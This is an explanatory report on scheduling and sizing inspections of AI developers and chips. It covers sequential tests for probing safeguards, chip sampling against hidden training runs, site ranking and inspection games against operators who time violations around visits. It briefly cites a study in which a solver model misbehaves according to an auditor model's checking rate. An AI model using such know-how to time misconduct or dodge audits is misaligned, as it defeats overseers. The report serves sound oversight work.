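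Kosmas and Ergun prove that if the chances of failure and closure never fall over time, the agency never has to compare waits longer than one period. If the risk is too high to wait one period, it will be at least as high in every later period, so a longer wait can't be better. Under some further conditions, the result also holds when an inspection may itself force the plant to close.

They tested the rule in simulations, with 100,000 runs for each setting. In one set, plants lasted about 21 periods on average before failing or closing. They compared the rule with a simpler one based on that average, which always scheduled the inspection for period 19. That inspection came before the disruption in 44% of runs. The table gives the results for the version in which inspections don't force closures.

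| Loss from a failure (d) | Recommended period | Inspected before the disruption | Average gain over the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 27 | 23% | 0.1 units |
| 18 | 15 | 59% | 0.1 units |
| 22 | 12 | 72% | 0.8 units |
| 30 | 8 | 88% | 3.0 units |

When failures cost little, the best rule caught fewer of them than the simple rule because keeping the plant running was worth more. An inspectorate that counted only the problems it caught would miss this. The gain at d = 30 was 155%, but this is large partly because the simple rule earned only 1.9 units.

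The rule worked less well when Kosmas and Ergun varied plants' deterioration rates without telling the agency. With larger variations and d at 14, waiting 60 periods did better than the recommended 27. With d at 18, the recommended rule did 1% worse than the simple one. Kosmas and Ergun also could not simulate whether the rule beats the FDA's own method of choosing plants, because the details of that method are not public.

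For AI, the proof's assumptions are a bigger problem than its arithmetic. The proof assumes that inspections are free and never wrong, that there is only one plant, and that the plant does not react to the schedule. The alarm example shows that a one-step comparison can give the wrong answer when tests err. The risk may also fall over time, for instance if a developer fixes the early faults in a new monitoring system. A verifier could still use the comparison as a quick first check, then calculate the value of longer waits wherever it expects the risk to fall.

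### When to end a visit

Within a visit, each probe is a small inspection with its own cost. Suppose inspectors repeatedly try to get past a safeguard, and a failure rate of 2% is acceptable but 6% is a violation. As in the running example, they want a false-alarm probability of 0.05 and a miss probability of 0.2. If they fix the number of probes in advance, they need about 116 by the usual approximation.

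The mathematician Abraham Wald published a test in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test, that lets them check after every probe. They keep a score that starts at 1 and measures how much better a rate of 6% explains the results than a rate of 2%. Each failure of the safeguard multiplies the score by 3 (6% divided by 2%). Each success multiplies it by 0.959 (94% divided by 98%). The inspectors stop in either of two cases:

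- The score reaches (1−β)/α, which is 16, and they report a violation.
- The score falls to β/(1−α), which is 0.21, and they report a clean result.

If the safeguard holds every time, the visit ends after 38 probes. One failure raises that to 65. Three failures in the first 15 probes are enough to report a violation. The test takes about 71 probes on average, 39% fewer than the fixed sample, whether the true failure rate is 2% or 6%.

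Both figures are approximate. An exact calculation puts the fixed sample at 131 probes, and the sequential test also averages somewhat more than 71, because a failure usually carries the score past 16. The test takes longest when the true rate is between the two, at about 3.7%, and a few visits will be very long. It therefore makes sense to cap the test's length, as Charnock and colleagues suggest for visits in general.

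In the running example, an alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by 16 and a clean result multiplies them by 0.21. The two limits in Wald's test match these numbers, so inspectors stop when their probes together provide as much evidence as one such inspection. This is only true if the probes are independent and the inspectors choose them at random from the situations the safeguard has to handle. Thirty-eight versions of the same prompt provide much less evidence than 38 different attempts.

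Wald's test requires the verifier to set the two error probabilities in advance. The verifier can derive them from the harm done by mistakes and delay. *Online Auditing of Information Flow* (Oren-Loberman, Azar and Huleihel, 2023) does this for a program that detects fake news. It assigns penalties for calling true news fake, for calling fake news true, and for every step during which fake news continues to spread. The best procedure is equivalent to a version of Wald's test. Similarly, a longer visit to inspect an AI model already in use does harm only if there is a violation. For a model awaiting release, a longer visit also delays a compliant developer, so the verifier would have to include a penalty for delay whether or not there is a violation.

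### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Inspectors often don't follow a plan as strict as Wald's. They use earlier results to decide what to try next, and stop when they run out of time or think they have seen enough. This makes ordinary statistics unreliable. A p-value is the chance of results at least as extreme as those observed if the safeguard meets the standard, and inspectors commonly report a violation when it falls below 5%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an inspector who checks the p-value after every probe, and is willing to continue indefinitely, is certain to report a violation eventually, even if the safeguard meets the standard.

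Inspectors can limit false alarms across repeated checks by measuring evidence as the winnings from a bet. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical methods, describes an e-value as the winnings from betting against a claim in a game that is fair if the claim is true. Suppose an inspector starts with 1 unit and bets against the claim that the safeguard fails at most 2% of the time. If the claim is true, the chance that the winnings ever reach 20 units is at most 5%. The inspector can therefore report a violation when the winnings reach 20 units and keep the false-alarm probability within that limit, however often anyone has checked and whatever the reason for stopping.

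Wald's score is one such bet. To let inspectors stop at any time, only the reporting limit has to change, from 16 to 20. Three failures are then enough to report a violation only if they come within the first ten probes, instead of the first 15.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary 95% interval for a model's score is valid only if the number of questions is fixed in advance. They instead use a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each question, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true score. An evaluator can therefore stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

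Hsu and Shekhar also tried to ask fewer questions by using older models' results to predict which questions would reveal most about a new model. In this preliminary work, choosing questions at random sometimes did better. Zhou and colleagues found that choosing cases in response to earlier results worked much better than following a fixed plan. These findings are compatible because Hsu and Shekhar estimate a model's average score, for which a random sample is already good, while Zhou and colleagues search for a weak spot.

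In one of their experiments, the system extracted information such as housing problems and drug use from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor that was not given the categories still learned to focus on those with low agreement. In a separate simulation, an auditor that was told where the fault was could demonstrate it with 15 to 25 cases.

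A search for faults can end early only if it finds one. Zhou and colleagues prove that an auditor running such a search cannot reliably declare a pass before using up a budget of cases set in advance, because the next case may reveal a fault to an auditor that is still learning. Wald's test can end early with a clean result because it measures only the average failure rate over random probes. Inspectors who want to know whether a safeguard has any serious weakness should therefore set a minimum number of probes for a pass.

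Even then, a pass is weak evidence that a system is sound if the search was poor. In the simulations, auditors that followed a fixed plan often passed systems that had a fault. Their statistics were correct, since those audits found nothing, but a reader could easily have taken a pass to mean that the system was sound.

### When people disagree about the numbers

Critics can object that the answer depends on numbers nobody can agree on. An AI company and a regulator may disagree widely about how bad it is to clear a violator, and neither can prove that the belief should start at 10%. The public bears most of the harm from a missed violation, while the operator pays for a wrongful stop. Mougan and colleagues accept that measurement can't settle how to weigh these losses and that regulators will have to make a value judgement.

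Often the disagreement doesn't affect the decision, which a verifier can check by varying the numbers. In the running example, comparing one inspection at a time, the plan is to inspect once and clear the site if the result is clean. Changing one number at a time leaves that plan the best for:

- any loss from clearing a violator between 49 and 217 units
- any starting belief between 5% and 20%

People whose estimates differ by a factor of four can therefore agree on what to do. The first inspection is also worth its cost for any miss probability up to 0.61. But errors in two estimates can together change the decision. If clearing a violator costs only 50 units and inspectors miss half of all violations, the inspection is worth 1.6 units, less than the 3 it costs. The verifier can use such cases to decide which estimate to improve first.

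A verifier can also publish the strength of its evidence and let others decide how much they need before acting. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* cites work showing that e-values remain valid when people choose the false-alarm probability after seeing the data. One regulator could open an investigation when the e-value reaches 20, while another waits for 100 before halting an operator.

The remaining option is to set limits on error rates, as in Wald's test, without putting a price on losses. This rule is easier to explain and audit, but choosing the limits still requires a judgement about losses. If only 1% of sites were in violation, for example, a test with 5% false alarms and 20% misses would produce about 50 false alarms for every eight violators caught. Deciding whether that is acceptable requires estimates of what a wrongful stop costs and how common violations are, which the limits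 were meant to make unnecessary.

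## Which facilities and models should be inspected first?

A verifier that cannot visit every site should start with those where a visit would prevent the most harm for its cost, which are not always the sites where a violation is most likely. It should also keep some visits for sites that look safe, because it learns little about places it never inspects. A random sample of chips or records at a site is likely to catch a violation that involves many of them, but will often miss one that involves only a few. The mathematics of these choices is well developed, but the field evidence comes from inspections of housing, restaurants, workplaces and factories, not AI.

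### Checking a random sample

Suppose an operator runs 20 AI systems, one of which has a fault, and inspectors check eight of the 20 at random. If a check of the faulty system finds the fault with probability 0.8, the audit catches it with probability 8/20 × 0.8, or 0.32. Three audits, each with a fresh random choice, catch it with probability 1 − 0.68³, or 0.69. This assumes that the fault lasts through all three audits and that missing it in one check doesn't make the next check more likely to miss it.

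Inspectors could raise the figure to 0.83 by starting each audit with systems they have not yet checked, since 24 checks are enough to cover every system once and four of them twice. But an operator could then predict their choices. After two audits, it would know that four of the third audit's eight checks will go to the four unchecked systems, leaving four for the other 16. If it moved a violation into one of those 16, inspectors would have a 25% chance of choosing that system instead of 40%.

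Faults are much easier to catch when there are several. If five of the 20 systems are faulty, a single audit of eight finds at least one fault with probability 0.88. In general, if k of n items are bad and inspectors choose m, then:

chance of choosing at least one bad item = 1 − C(n−k, m) / C(n, m)

C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) compares choosing m items from n with choosing each item independently with probability s. If k items are bad, the second method has a 1 − (1−s)^k chance of choosing at least one of them. With s at 10%, that chance is more than 99% if there are fifty bad items, but only 10% if there is one.

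Inspecting a fixed number of items and giving each item a separate chance of inspection usually produce similar results, but they can differ when the sample is small. If half of 100 items are bad and inspectors check exactly one at random, they choose a bad item 50% of the time. If they instead give each item a separate 1% chance, they choose at least one bad item only 39.5% of the time, because 37% of the time they choose nothing. A verifier with a small sample should therefore fix its size in advance.

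*Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) reports a test of sampling on 1,000 stored files. When ten files had been altered, random samples of 300 caught at least one of them 97% of the time. A single altered file would turn up in only 30% of such samples. Sampling caused all the misses. In the full audits, the check found all 2,205 altered files and wrongly flagged none of the 32,795 others, an accuracy that AI inspectors' checks rarely match.

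The same arithmetic applies to a customer who wants to know whether a company trained or ran a model as promised. In an example from *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the customer rechecks ten of 1,000 blocks of computation. If the company tampered with 100 blocks, the customer has a 65% chance of catching it. Some kinds of cheating, such as cutting training short, would show up in particular blocks. By adding a few checks there, the customer can catch most such cheating almost every time.

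As a rule of thumb, if a share f of the items is bad, about 3/f checks give a 95% chance of including a bad one. That means 60 checks if 5% are bad and 3,000 if 0.1% are, whether the operator has a hundred thousand items or ten million. The rule fails for a single bad item. Inspectors would have to check 95,000 out of 100,000 chips to have a 95% chance of including one particular chip.

### Sampling chips

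Shavit worked out in 2023 how many chips inspectors would have to check to catch a prohibited training run. For each chip, they would confirm the serial number, read the log of saved model fragments and look for signs of tampering. One chip with an incriminating fragment would be enough to begin exposing the whole run.

For a randomly chosen chip to provide evidence, it must have taken part in the run and have saved a fragment since the last inspection. If chips save f fragments a day on average, at random moments, and inspectors come every T days, then:

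chance that one chip provides evidence = share of chips used × (1 − e^(−fT))

With one fragment every ten days and monthly inspections, 95% of the chips in the run would have saved at least one. Take an owner with 100,000 H100s and a limit of about 10²⁵ operations. Shavit assumes that chips work at full rated speed, so reaching the limit in 30 days takes about 3,800 of them, or 3.8% of the stock. A random chip therefore provides evidence 3.6% of the time, and inspectors need to check about 63 a month to have a 90% chance of catching the run. Shavit's own figures for this owner show how quickly the work shrinks as runs grow:

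| Training operations | Example | Chips to check per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3 | 24,300 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ | PaLM | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | Projected model | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Larger projected model | 60 |

The guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the limit, because a fragment saved before the limit doesn't prove a violation. An operator gains little by using fewer chips for longer, since inspectors then get more chances to sample each chip.

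The location of the chips also matters if inspectors visit only some data centres to save on travel. Suppose the 100,000 chips are in 20 data centres of 5,000 each, and the run uses 3,800 chips at one of them. Inspectors who draw 64 chips from the full list have about a 90% chance of catching the run. If they instead draw eight data centres and check eight chips at each, the chance drops to 40%, because the eight have to include the right one. If the operator had spread the run evenly over all 20 data centres, either method would catch it about 90% of the time. Shavit suggests bringing the chosen servers to a neutral site, which would let inspectors draw individual chips from the full list without travelling to every data centre.

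He estimated that finding a 10²⁵-operation run anywhere in the world would take 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. He assumed that there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and that each inspector could make 1,000 checks a year. Koopmanschap and Barten counted 20.2 million frontier chips, which would require about 470 inspectors if each chip were that fast.

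These numbers hold only for chips that are on the list and keep logs. Several owners could each lend a few chips to a joint run, so the verifier would have to sample from all their chips together. Shavit also expects to exempt some chips, because nobody can yet reliably tell AI training from work such as climate modelling. The verifier has to find unlisted chips by other means. Koopmanschap and Barten give a threshold for detectable sites, but caution that it comes from a single analysis.

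Later proposals rely less on the chip. Baker and colleagues warn that owners may have to replace insecure chips before anyone can trust features built into them, but that owners could add some external sensors and network taps to the chips they already have. The cable device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would record a timestamped digital fingerprint of all traffic into and out of a cluster. The operator would later have to show, on request, that its declared work matches the fingerprints. This suits random sampling because the record exists before anyone chooses what to check, so the operator cannot wait to see which items are chosen and then fix only those.

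### Ranking sites by risk

Random sampling does not use what the verifier already knows. The FDA has used such knowledge since 2005 to choose which drug plants to inspect, with a site-selection model that gives each plant a risk score. According to Kosmas and Ergun, the model's inputs include the type of facility, the time since the last inspection, the plant's record and the risks of its products. The score leaves out how a halt in production would affect public health, so two equally risky plants could get the same score even if one is the only maker of an essential drug.

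An AI verifier should consider the consequences of a violation when choosing what to inspect first. If two developers have equally weak monitoring but one has a far more capable model, the verifier should inspect that developer first. It should also consider how likely an inspection is to detect a violation if one exists.

Past inspection records are an obvious source for such scores, but they also reflect who did the inspecting. Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, examined a model that Chicago's data scientists had built to rank restaurants, using records of about 18,000 inspections. In a two-month simulation, inspecting the highest-ranked restaurants first would have found critical violations seven days sooner on average.

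One of the model's main inputs was which group of inspectors would make the visit. The strictest group cited critical violations in 41% of its inspections and the most lenient in 2.5%. Singh and colleagues compared restaurants that more than one group had visited and confirmed that the difference came from the inspectors. The ranking therefore favoured districts with strict inspectors. In two of the city's nine districts, inspectors following the model's schedule would have found violations at least ten days later than the average for that schedule.

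Two simple changes worked better than retraining the model. Analysts could hide the inspectors' identities when calculating the scores, or use the scores only to reorder each inspector's own list. AI verifiers will face a similar problem if one team spends months inside one company and another team gets a week at another. The first team will probably find more faults, and inspectors who ranked companies by those findings would return to the company that had given them the most access.

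### When uninspected sites keep changing

A ranking goes out of date because sites change whether or not anyone visits them. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a restless bandit. In the classic bandit problem, a player chooses which of several slot machines ("bandits") to play without knowing their odds, and each machine stays as it was until somebody plays it. *Optimal Policies for Observing Time Series and Related Restless Bandit Problems* (2017) explains that in the restless version, a machine can change while nobody is playing it, and the player may be able to play several at once. For a verifier, the machines are sites and each play is a visit.

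Finding the best plan for many restless sites is usually impractical. In 1988, Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut of calculating a number for each site separately and visiting the sites with the highest numbers. This number, the Whittle index, is the price of a visit at which visiting now and waiting would be equally good. *Scheduling Kalman Filters in Continuous Time* (2008) compares it to a tax on measurements. A site that would still be worth measuring at a higher tax should be visited sooner.

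The formula for the cheapest interval, from earlier, gives a simple version. If inspectors never miss a violation and the operator ends it as soon as they find it, visiting every t years is cheapest when a visit costs λdt²/2, where d is the harm per year of an undetected violation. Therefore, for a site last visited t years ago:

Whittle index ≈ λdt²/2

Suppose a verifier has three sites and can make one visit this month:

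| Site | Violation rate per year | Harm per year of violation | Months since last visit | Belief | Expected harm per year at present | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 100 | 8 | 12% | 12 | 4.4 |
| B | 1 | 100 | 2 | 15% | 15 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 400 | 4 | 3% | 13 | 2.2 |

The visit should go to site A, even though site B has the highest probability of a violation and the highest expected harm. Inspecting B would remove a 15% chance of a violation, but that chance would return within two months. Inspecting A would remove a 12% chance, which would take eight months to return. The index is roughly the present expected harm multiplied by half the time it took to build up, so it ranks sites higher when the benefit of a visit lasts longer.

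After the visit, A's index falls to zero while the others keep rising. A month later C is at 3.5 and B at 3.1, so the verifier visits C next. It visits B a month after that, when B's index has reached 5.6. The index also shows whether the verifier has enough staff. A visit costs 3 units, so only A was worth visiting in the first month, but both C and B were in the second. If several sites stay above 3 for long, hiring another inspector would probably be worth the cost.

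The method requires that, as the price of a visit rises, the set of beliefs at which a visit is worthwhile only shrinks. Whittle himself found a case where this condition fails, but *A near-optimal maintenance policy for automated DR devices* (2014) proves that it holds for a problem much like the verifier's. In that problem, an electricity company has many devices that cut customers' power use at busy times, and before each such event it must decide which few to inspect and reset.

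Less is known about how to rank sites when tests err. *Restless bandits with imperfect binary feedback* (2026) traces the exact formulas for a related sensing problem to work that assumed perfect detection. A verifier whose inspections miss violations may have to calculate the index numerically. The calculation would use the verifier's belief about whether a site is in violation instead of the time since the last visit, so a site with a recent alarm would go straight to the top of the list.

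### Why past data can be worthless

In the example above, the verifier knew each site's violation rate. Usually it can learn how risky a site is only by inspecting it. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) show in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* how this can make the inspection data useless.

In their model, the risk at a site switches between high and low without anyone seeing it. Violations happen only while the risk is high. The verifier chooses how intensively to monitor, from y = 0 (not at all) to y = 1 (fully), and detects each violation with probability y. Here p is the belief that the risk is high, not that a violation is present. A detection sends p to 1, because violations occur only at high risk. Between detections, p changes at this rate:

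change in p per year = ρ_L(1−p) − ρ_H p − vyp(1−p)

ρ_L is the rate at which low risk turns high, ρ_H the rate at which high risk turns low, and v the rate of violations while the risk is high. The first two terms describe how the site changes by itself. The last is what the verifier learns from finding nothing. It's zero when y is zero, because finding nothing is no news if nobody looked.

Take some values from one of the paper's own illustrations. The risk switches once a year on average in each direction, there are four violations a year while it is high, each undetected violation costs 1 unit, and full monitoring costs 1.5 units a year. Che and colleagues compare three policies:

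- **Ignoring the data.** The verifier knows only that the risk is high half of the time. Without monitoring it would lose 2 units a year, so it monitors fully and pays 1.5.
- **Using the data myopically.** The verifier updates p but monitors only when the immediate benefit, 4p, is at least 1.5, that is when p is at least 0.375.
- **Using the data with an eye to the future.** The verifier also counts what it will learn, so it keeps monitoring at lower beliefs.

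The myopic policy cuts monitoring when the risk is low, but it saves nothing compared with constant full monitoring. When p is above 0.375, the verifier monitors fully and pays 1.5 units a year. As it finds nothing, p falls to 0.375 and stays there, because if p fell any lower, monitoring would stop and p would drift back up. At exactly 0.375, a year of monitoring costs as much as the violations it would stop, so the verifier loses 1.5 units a year however much it monitors. The policy would save money only while p was below 0.375, and p never falls that far.

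If the verifier keeps monitoring, p does fall to 0.29. With these values, the average loss under this policy is about 1.42 units a year, around 5% less than under either of the other policies. Once p reaches 0.29, the verifier monitors at about half intensity. This is just enough for the lack of detections to cancel the natural rise in risk, so p stays level until a detection returns it to 1. If the verifier stopped completely, it wouldn't notice when the site became dangerous again.

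The best policy stops monitoring when violations are so rare that looking for them is never worth the cost, and monitors fully all the time when they are very common. In both cases the right decision is always the same, so data make no difference in the long run.

The result also depends on violations being discovered only through monitoring. If whistleblowers or victims report enough of them, the verifier keeps learning about sites it isn't monitoring, and even the myopic policy can do better than ignoring the data. An AI verifier with a good channel for employees' reports could therefore inspect seemingly safe sites less often.

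Che and colleagues then let people decide whether to commit violations. People commit them only if they expect so little monitoring that the benefit outweighs the expected penalty. If the verifier wants to learn, it monitors more than the immediate benefit would justify, which deters some violations. But if potential violators see the same data as the verifier, they can calculate its belief at every moment. They then commit just enough violations that the verifier gains nothing from extra monitoring, and all three policies cost the same.

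For several sites, Che and colleagues recommend the Whittle index, calculated to include the value of learning. They note that the proofs that it is near-optimal apply to large numbers of sites and need further conditions. A verifier with a few sites can't rely on those proofs, but it can compare complete schedules directly.

### What happened when inspectors chose their targets

New York City used data from several departments to predict which homes their owners had illegally divided into smaller units, a serious fire hazard. Inspectors had previously followed up the complaints that seemed most urgent, and on 13% of those visits they found conditions bad enough for an order to vacate. With the predictions, the share rose to more than 70%. These figures come from a book by Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier that Che and colleagues quote. They compare two periods without a control group, and they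 measure orders to vacate instead of fires prevented. They also don't show how many dangerous buildings the predictions missed, which could be many even if most inspected buildings had violations.

Better evidence comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which chose some of its inspections at random from a list of dangerous workplaces. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compares the inspected workplaces with similar ones that were not chosen. An inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or about 2.4 injuries, over the next five years.

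They then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries other ways of choosing workplaces would have prevented. Inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most could have prevented more than twice as many injuries. Inspecting those with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. No agency has tried either rule in the field, but the comparison suggests that a verifier can get most of the benefit from a fairly crude ranking.

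Extra inspections may achieve little if they are not targeted. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and the extra visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself.

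When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Duflo and her co-authors used a statistical model fitted to the experiment to estimate that these visits cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. But the regulator had poor information, and they concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

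Both studies support targeting, but both relied on randomly assigned visits. Without random assignment, nobody could have told whether inspected sites improved because of the inspections or already differed from the others.

### Choosing among a few very large operators

AI verifiers can't copy Chicago's method directly, because the city had thousands of past inspections to learn from and outsiders have inspected only a few AI companies from the inside. For now, verifiers have to rank AI companies mainly by judging how capable their models are, how quickly the models change, and how well the safeguards have worked. OSHA's experience suggests that even a rough ranking by expected harm is useful.

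Random sampling of whole companies makes little sense when there are so few. If the verifier inspects two of five companies at random, it catches a violation at one of the five with probability 2/5 × 0.8 = 0.32, the same as in the example with 20 systems, and leaves three possibly dangerous developers unexamined. The verifier should visit all five and sample randomly inside each one, where there are thousands of chips, job records and agent transcripts. Random selection is also still useful for smaller data centres, because there are many of them.

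Large AI companies also resemble Che and colleagues' informed violators more than the uninformed ones, because a company knows when inspectors last came, what they found and often what worried them. To keep an advantage, the verifier needs information that the company doesn't have, such as reports from the company's employees or findings at its competitors. The verifier could also keep the details of its ranking private, as the FDA does. If it published the general factors but not their weights, outsiders could still object to an unreasonable factor.

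Sites at the bottom of any ranking may never be inspected. US law used to prevent this for drug factories by requiring the FDA to inspect each one at least every two years, but the agency struggled to do so with its limited staff. In 2012 Congress extended inspections to foreign as well as domestic plants and dropped the fixed minimum, which left the schedule to the risk scores. Kosmas and Ergun cite research on generic drug makers which found that more frequent inspections reduced recalls most at plants previously inspected less than once every two years. This supports having some minimum, although it doesn't show that two years is the right one.

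The cost formula gives a rough idea of what a minimum is worth. Suppose an AI site has a violation rate of 0.05 a year and an undetected violation there costs 20 units a year. With the running example's visit cost and miss probability, the best interval is two years, and inspections cost 1.5 units a year. Now suppose the ranking was wrong and the site is really like the data centre in the running example. The total cost of visiting every two years is then about 25 units a year, compared with 13.4 at the best interval. Without any visits, however, a violation would eventually begin and cost 100 units a year for as long as it stayed hidden.

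A verifier that can't afford a minimum number of visits to every site could reserve perhaps one in ten visits for a random draw among low-ranked sites. These visits would also test the ranking. If they found violations about as often as the targeted visits did, the ranking would be of little use. The test would need many visits, though. After 30 random visits without an alarm, if inspectors miss 20% of violations, the verifier could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 12% of low-ranked sites are in violation.

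## How should visits be timed when an operator may plan a violation around them?

A verifier can deter planned violations by committing to how often it will inspect while keeping the dates secret. In the example below, a 25% chance of a visit in each period is enough. If an operator may violate anyway and the harm grows with time, the verifier should choose a random date in the earlier part of the period. These results are proofs about abstract models, most of them designed for nuclear safeguards or pollution control.

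### When an operator complies

Suppose an operator gains g from a violation and pays a penalty F if inspectors catch it. If they come with probability q and miss a violation with probability β, the expected penalty is q(1−β)F. An operator that cares only about its own expected gain therefore complies if:

q(1−β)F ≥ g

Suppose an operator gains 10 units from a violation and faces a penalty of 50 if caught. To deter the operator, the chance of an inspection in each period (q) has to be at least 0.25 when the chance that an inspection misses the violation (β) is 0.2, and at least 0.4 when β is 0.5. If β is above 0.8, even an inspection in every period won't deter the operator. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same kind of limit for a state that has signed an arms control treaty.

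In this condition, β is the chance that an inspection misses the violation the operator would choose, which is probably one that inspectors are bad at finding. If the operator knows of a violation that inspections always miss, it can choose that one, and β is then 1.

False alarms weaken deterrence a little, because complying no longer protects the operator completely. If a wrongful stop costs the operator 20 units and happens in 5% of inspections, q has to rise from 25% to 25.6%. If the test wrongly flagged half of all compliant operators, q would have to rise to 33%.

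### Why a higher penalty may not reduce violations

Suppose the verifier decides afresh in each period whether to inspect. If it expected every operator to comply, it would skip the visit to save money. Operators would then start to violate, which would make inspections worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random and neither can do better by changing its own probabilities.

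In the running example, operators are indifferent between complying and violating when the chance of an inspection is 25%. The verifier is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when 4.9% of operators violate, because at that rate an inspection is just worth its cost. If the penalty doubles to 100 units, inspecting 12.5% of the time is enough to keep operators indifferent. The violation rate stays at 4.9% because it depends on the verifier's costs, not on the penalty. Avenhaus obtains the same result from a formula that includes the verifier's losses and the test's error probabilities but not the penalty.

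Cheaper inspections reduce violations in this equilibrium. If a visit cost 1 unit instead of 3, the verifier would find it worthwhile at a violation rate of 2.5%, so the rate would settle there.

A higher penalty also deters violations if the verifier keeps the money. Avenhaus's example is ticket inspection on Munich's public transport, where the equilibrium share of fare dodgers is the cost of checking a passenger divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves the share. At equilibrium, fines should exactly cover the cost of inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. One reason Avenhaus suggests is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time. Paying an AI verifier out of fines would reward it for false alarms, so this is a risky way to strengthen deterrence.

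The same problem can arise when one AI model checks another during training. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that chooses whether to check the answers. In the mixed equilibrium, a larger penalty for the solver leads to fewer audits, while the rate of misbehaviour depends on the auditor's rewards. Training doesn't generally settle at this equilibrium, so the researchers used a program that keeps adjusting both models' rewards. On programming tasks, it reduced false answers by up to 52% compared with their best baselines. This evidence comes from training a small model, not from inspecting companies, but the inspector's reward for checking matters in both cases.

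### Committing to a probability

The verifier does much better if it announces an inspection probability and keeps to it. In the example, the operator complies when that probability is 26%, slightly above the threshold. The verifier then spends about 1 unit per period on visits and false alarms, compared with an expected loss of 4.9 units in the mixed equilibrium. With this commitment, higher penalties also help, because doubling the penalty lets the verifier halve its inspections without losing compliance.

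The promise is hard to keep because, once the policy deters violations, every inspection of a compliant site looks like a waste of money, and a verifier under budget pressure will want to skip some. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes a commitment in which a "roulette wheel", or another device with verifiable odds, determines whether inspectors go. A law could fix the odds and the budget for several years. The verifier could publish the odds and, after each period, proof of the draw, without revealing any date in advance.

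The verifier should also inspect somewhat more often than its estimates require, since it doesn't know exactly what an operator would gain from a violation. An inspection probability of 26% deters only operators who would gain less than 10.4 units. If some would gain 15 units, the verifier needs a probability of 37.5%.

Avenhaus considers a verifier that always inspects but commits to how sensitive its test will be. A more sensitive test catches more violations but also raises more false alarms, so the best choice is the least sensitive test that still deters violations. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) applies the same principle to inspections over time and finds that, under reasonable assumptions, operators comply.

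Arms control officials have objected that such models assume states will break treaties they have ratified. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would gain by cheating.

### The best date for one hidden visit

Often a violation does more harm the longer it lasts, unlike the single acts considered so far, and the operator can choose when to start. Suppose the verifier makes one visit during the year and a perfect check at the end. If the operator knows that the visit will be at mid-year, it can start the violation on 1 January or just after the visit. Either way, it has six months before anyone finds out.

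Choosing the date at random doesn't necessarily help. If every day of the year is equally likely, an operator that starts on 1 January still has six months on average before the visit, and late visits save little time because they come so close to the final check.

*Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (Diamond, 1982) finds the random timing that minimizes the expected delay in detection against an operator that picks the best moment to start a violation. Let the year run from 0 to 1, and let h(t) be the probability density of a visit at time t, so the chance of a visit in a short time dt is h(t)dt. An operator that waits for dt loses that much time in violation. But if the visit happens while it waits, it can then violate undetected for the rest of the year, 1−t. The expected gain from waiting equals the loss when h(t)(1−t) = 1.

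The density is therefore 1/(1−t), which rises until the total probability reaches 100%, 63% of the way through the year. No visit comes after that, so an operator that starts a violation then has the remaining 37% of the year (1/e), or 4.4 months. Every earlier start gives the same expected delay, so the operator can't gain by choosing one of those times instead.

Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, add test errors. The operator doesn't notice the visit unless it raises a false alarm, which further investigation then clears up. If the visit is at time S and the operator plans to start at time T, the expected delay is:

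- α(1−S) + (1−α)(1−T) if the visit comes before the planned start
- (1−β)(S−T) + β(1−T) if it comes at or after the start

In the first formula, the operator learns from a false alarm that the only visit is over, and starts the violation at once. If there is no false alarm, the operator starts it as planned. In the second formula, inspectors either find the violation at S or miss it, in which case it lasts until the end of the year.

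The operator is again indifferent about when to start if the gain from waiting equals the loss:

(1−β)(1−t)h(t) = 1 − αH(t)

H(t) is the probability that the visit has taken place by time t. The left side is the gain from avoiding a visit that would have found the violation. The right side is the time lost by waiting, reduced by the chance that a false alarm has already prompted the operator to start. The solution is:

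H(t) = [1 − (1−t)^(α/(1−β))] / α

With the running example's α of 0.05 and β of 0.2, H(t) reaches 1 at 56% of the year, so the visit always comes before then. The expected delay, which game theorists call the value of the game, is:

α/(1−β+α) + (1−β)(1−α)^((1−β+α)/α) / (1−β+α) = 0.45

The delay is 45% of the year, or 5.4 months. Almost all of the increase from Diamond's 37% comes from misses, since the delay would still be 44.9% with no false alarms.

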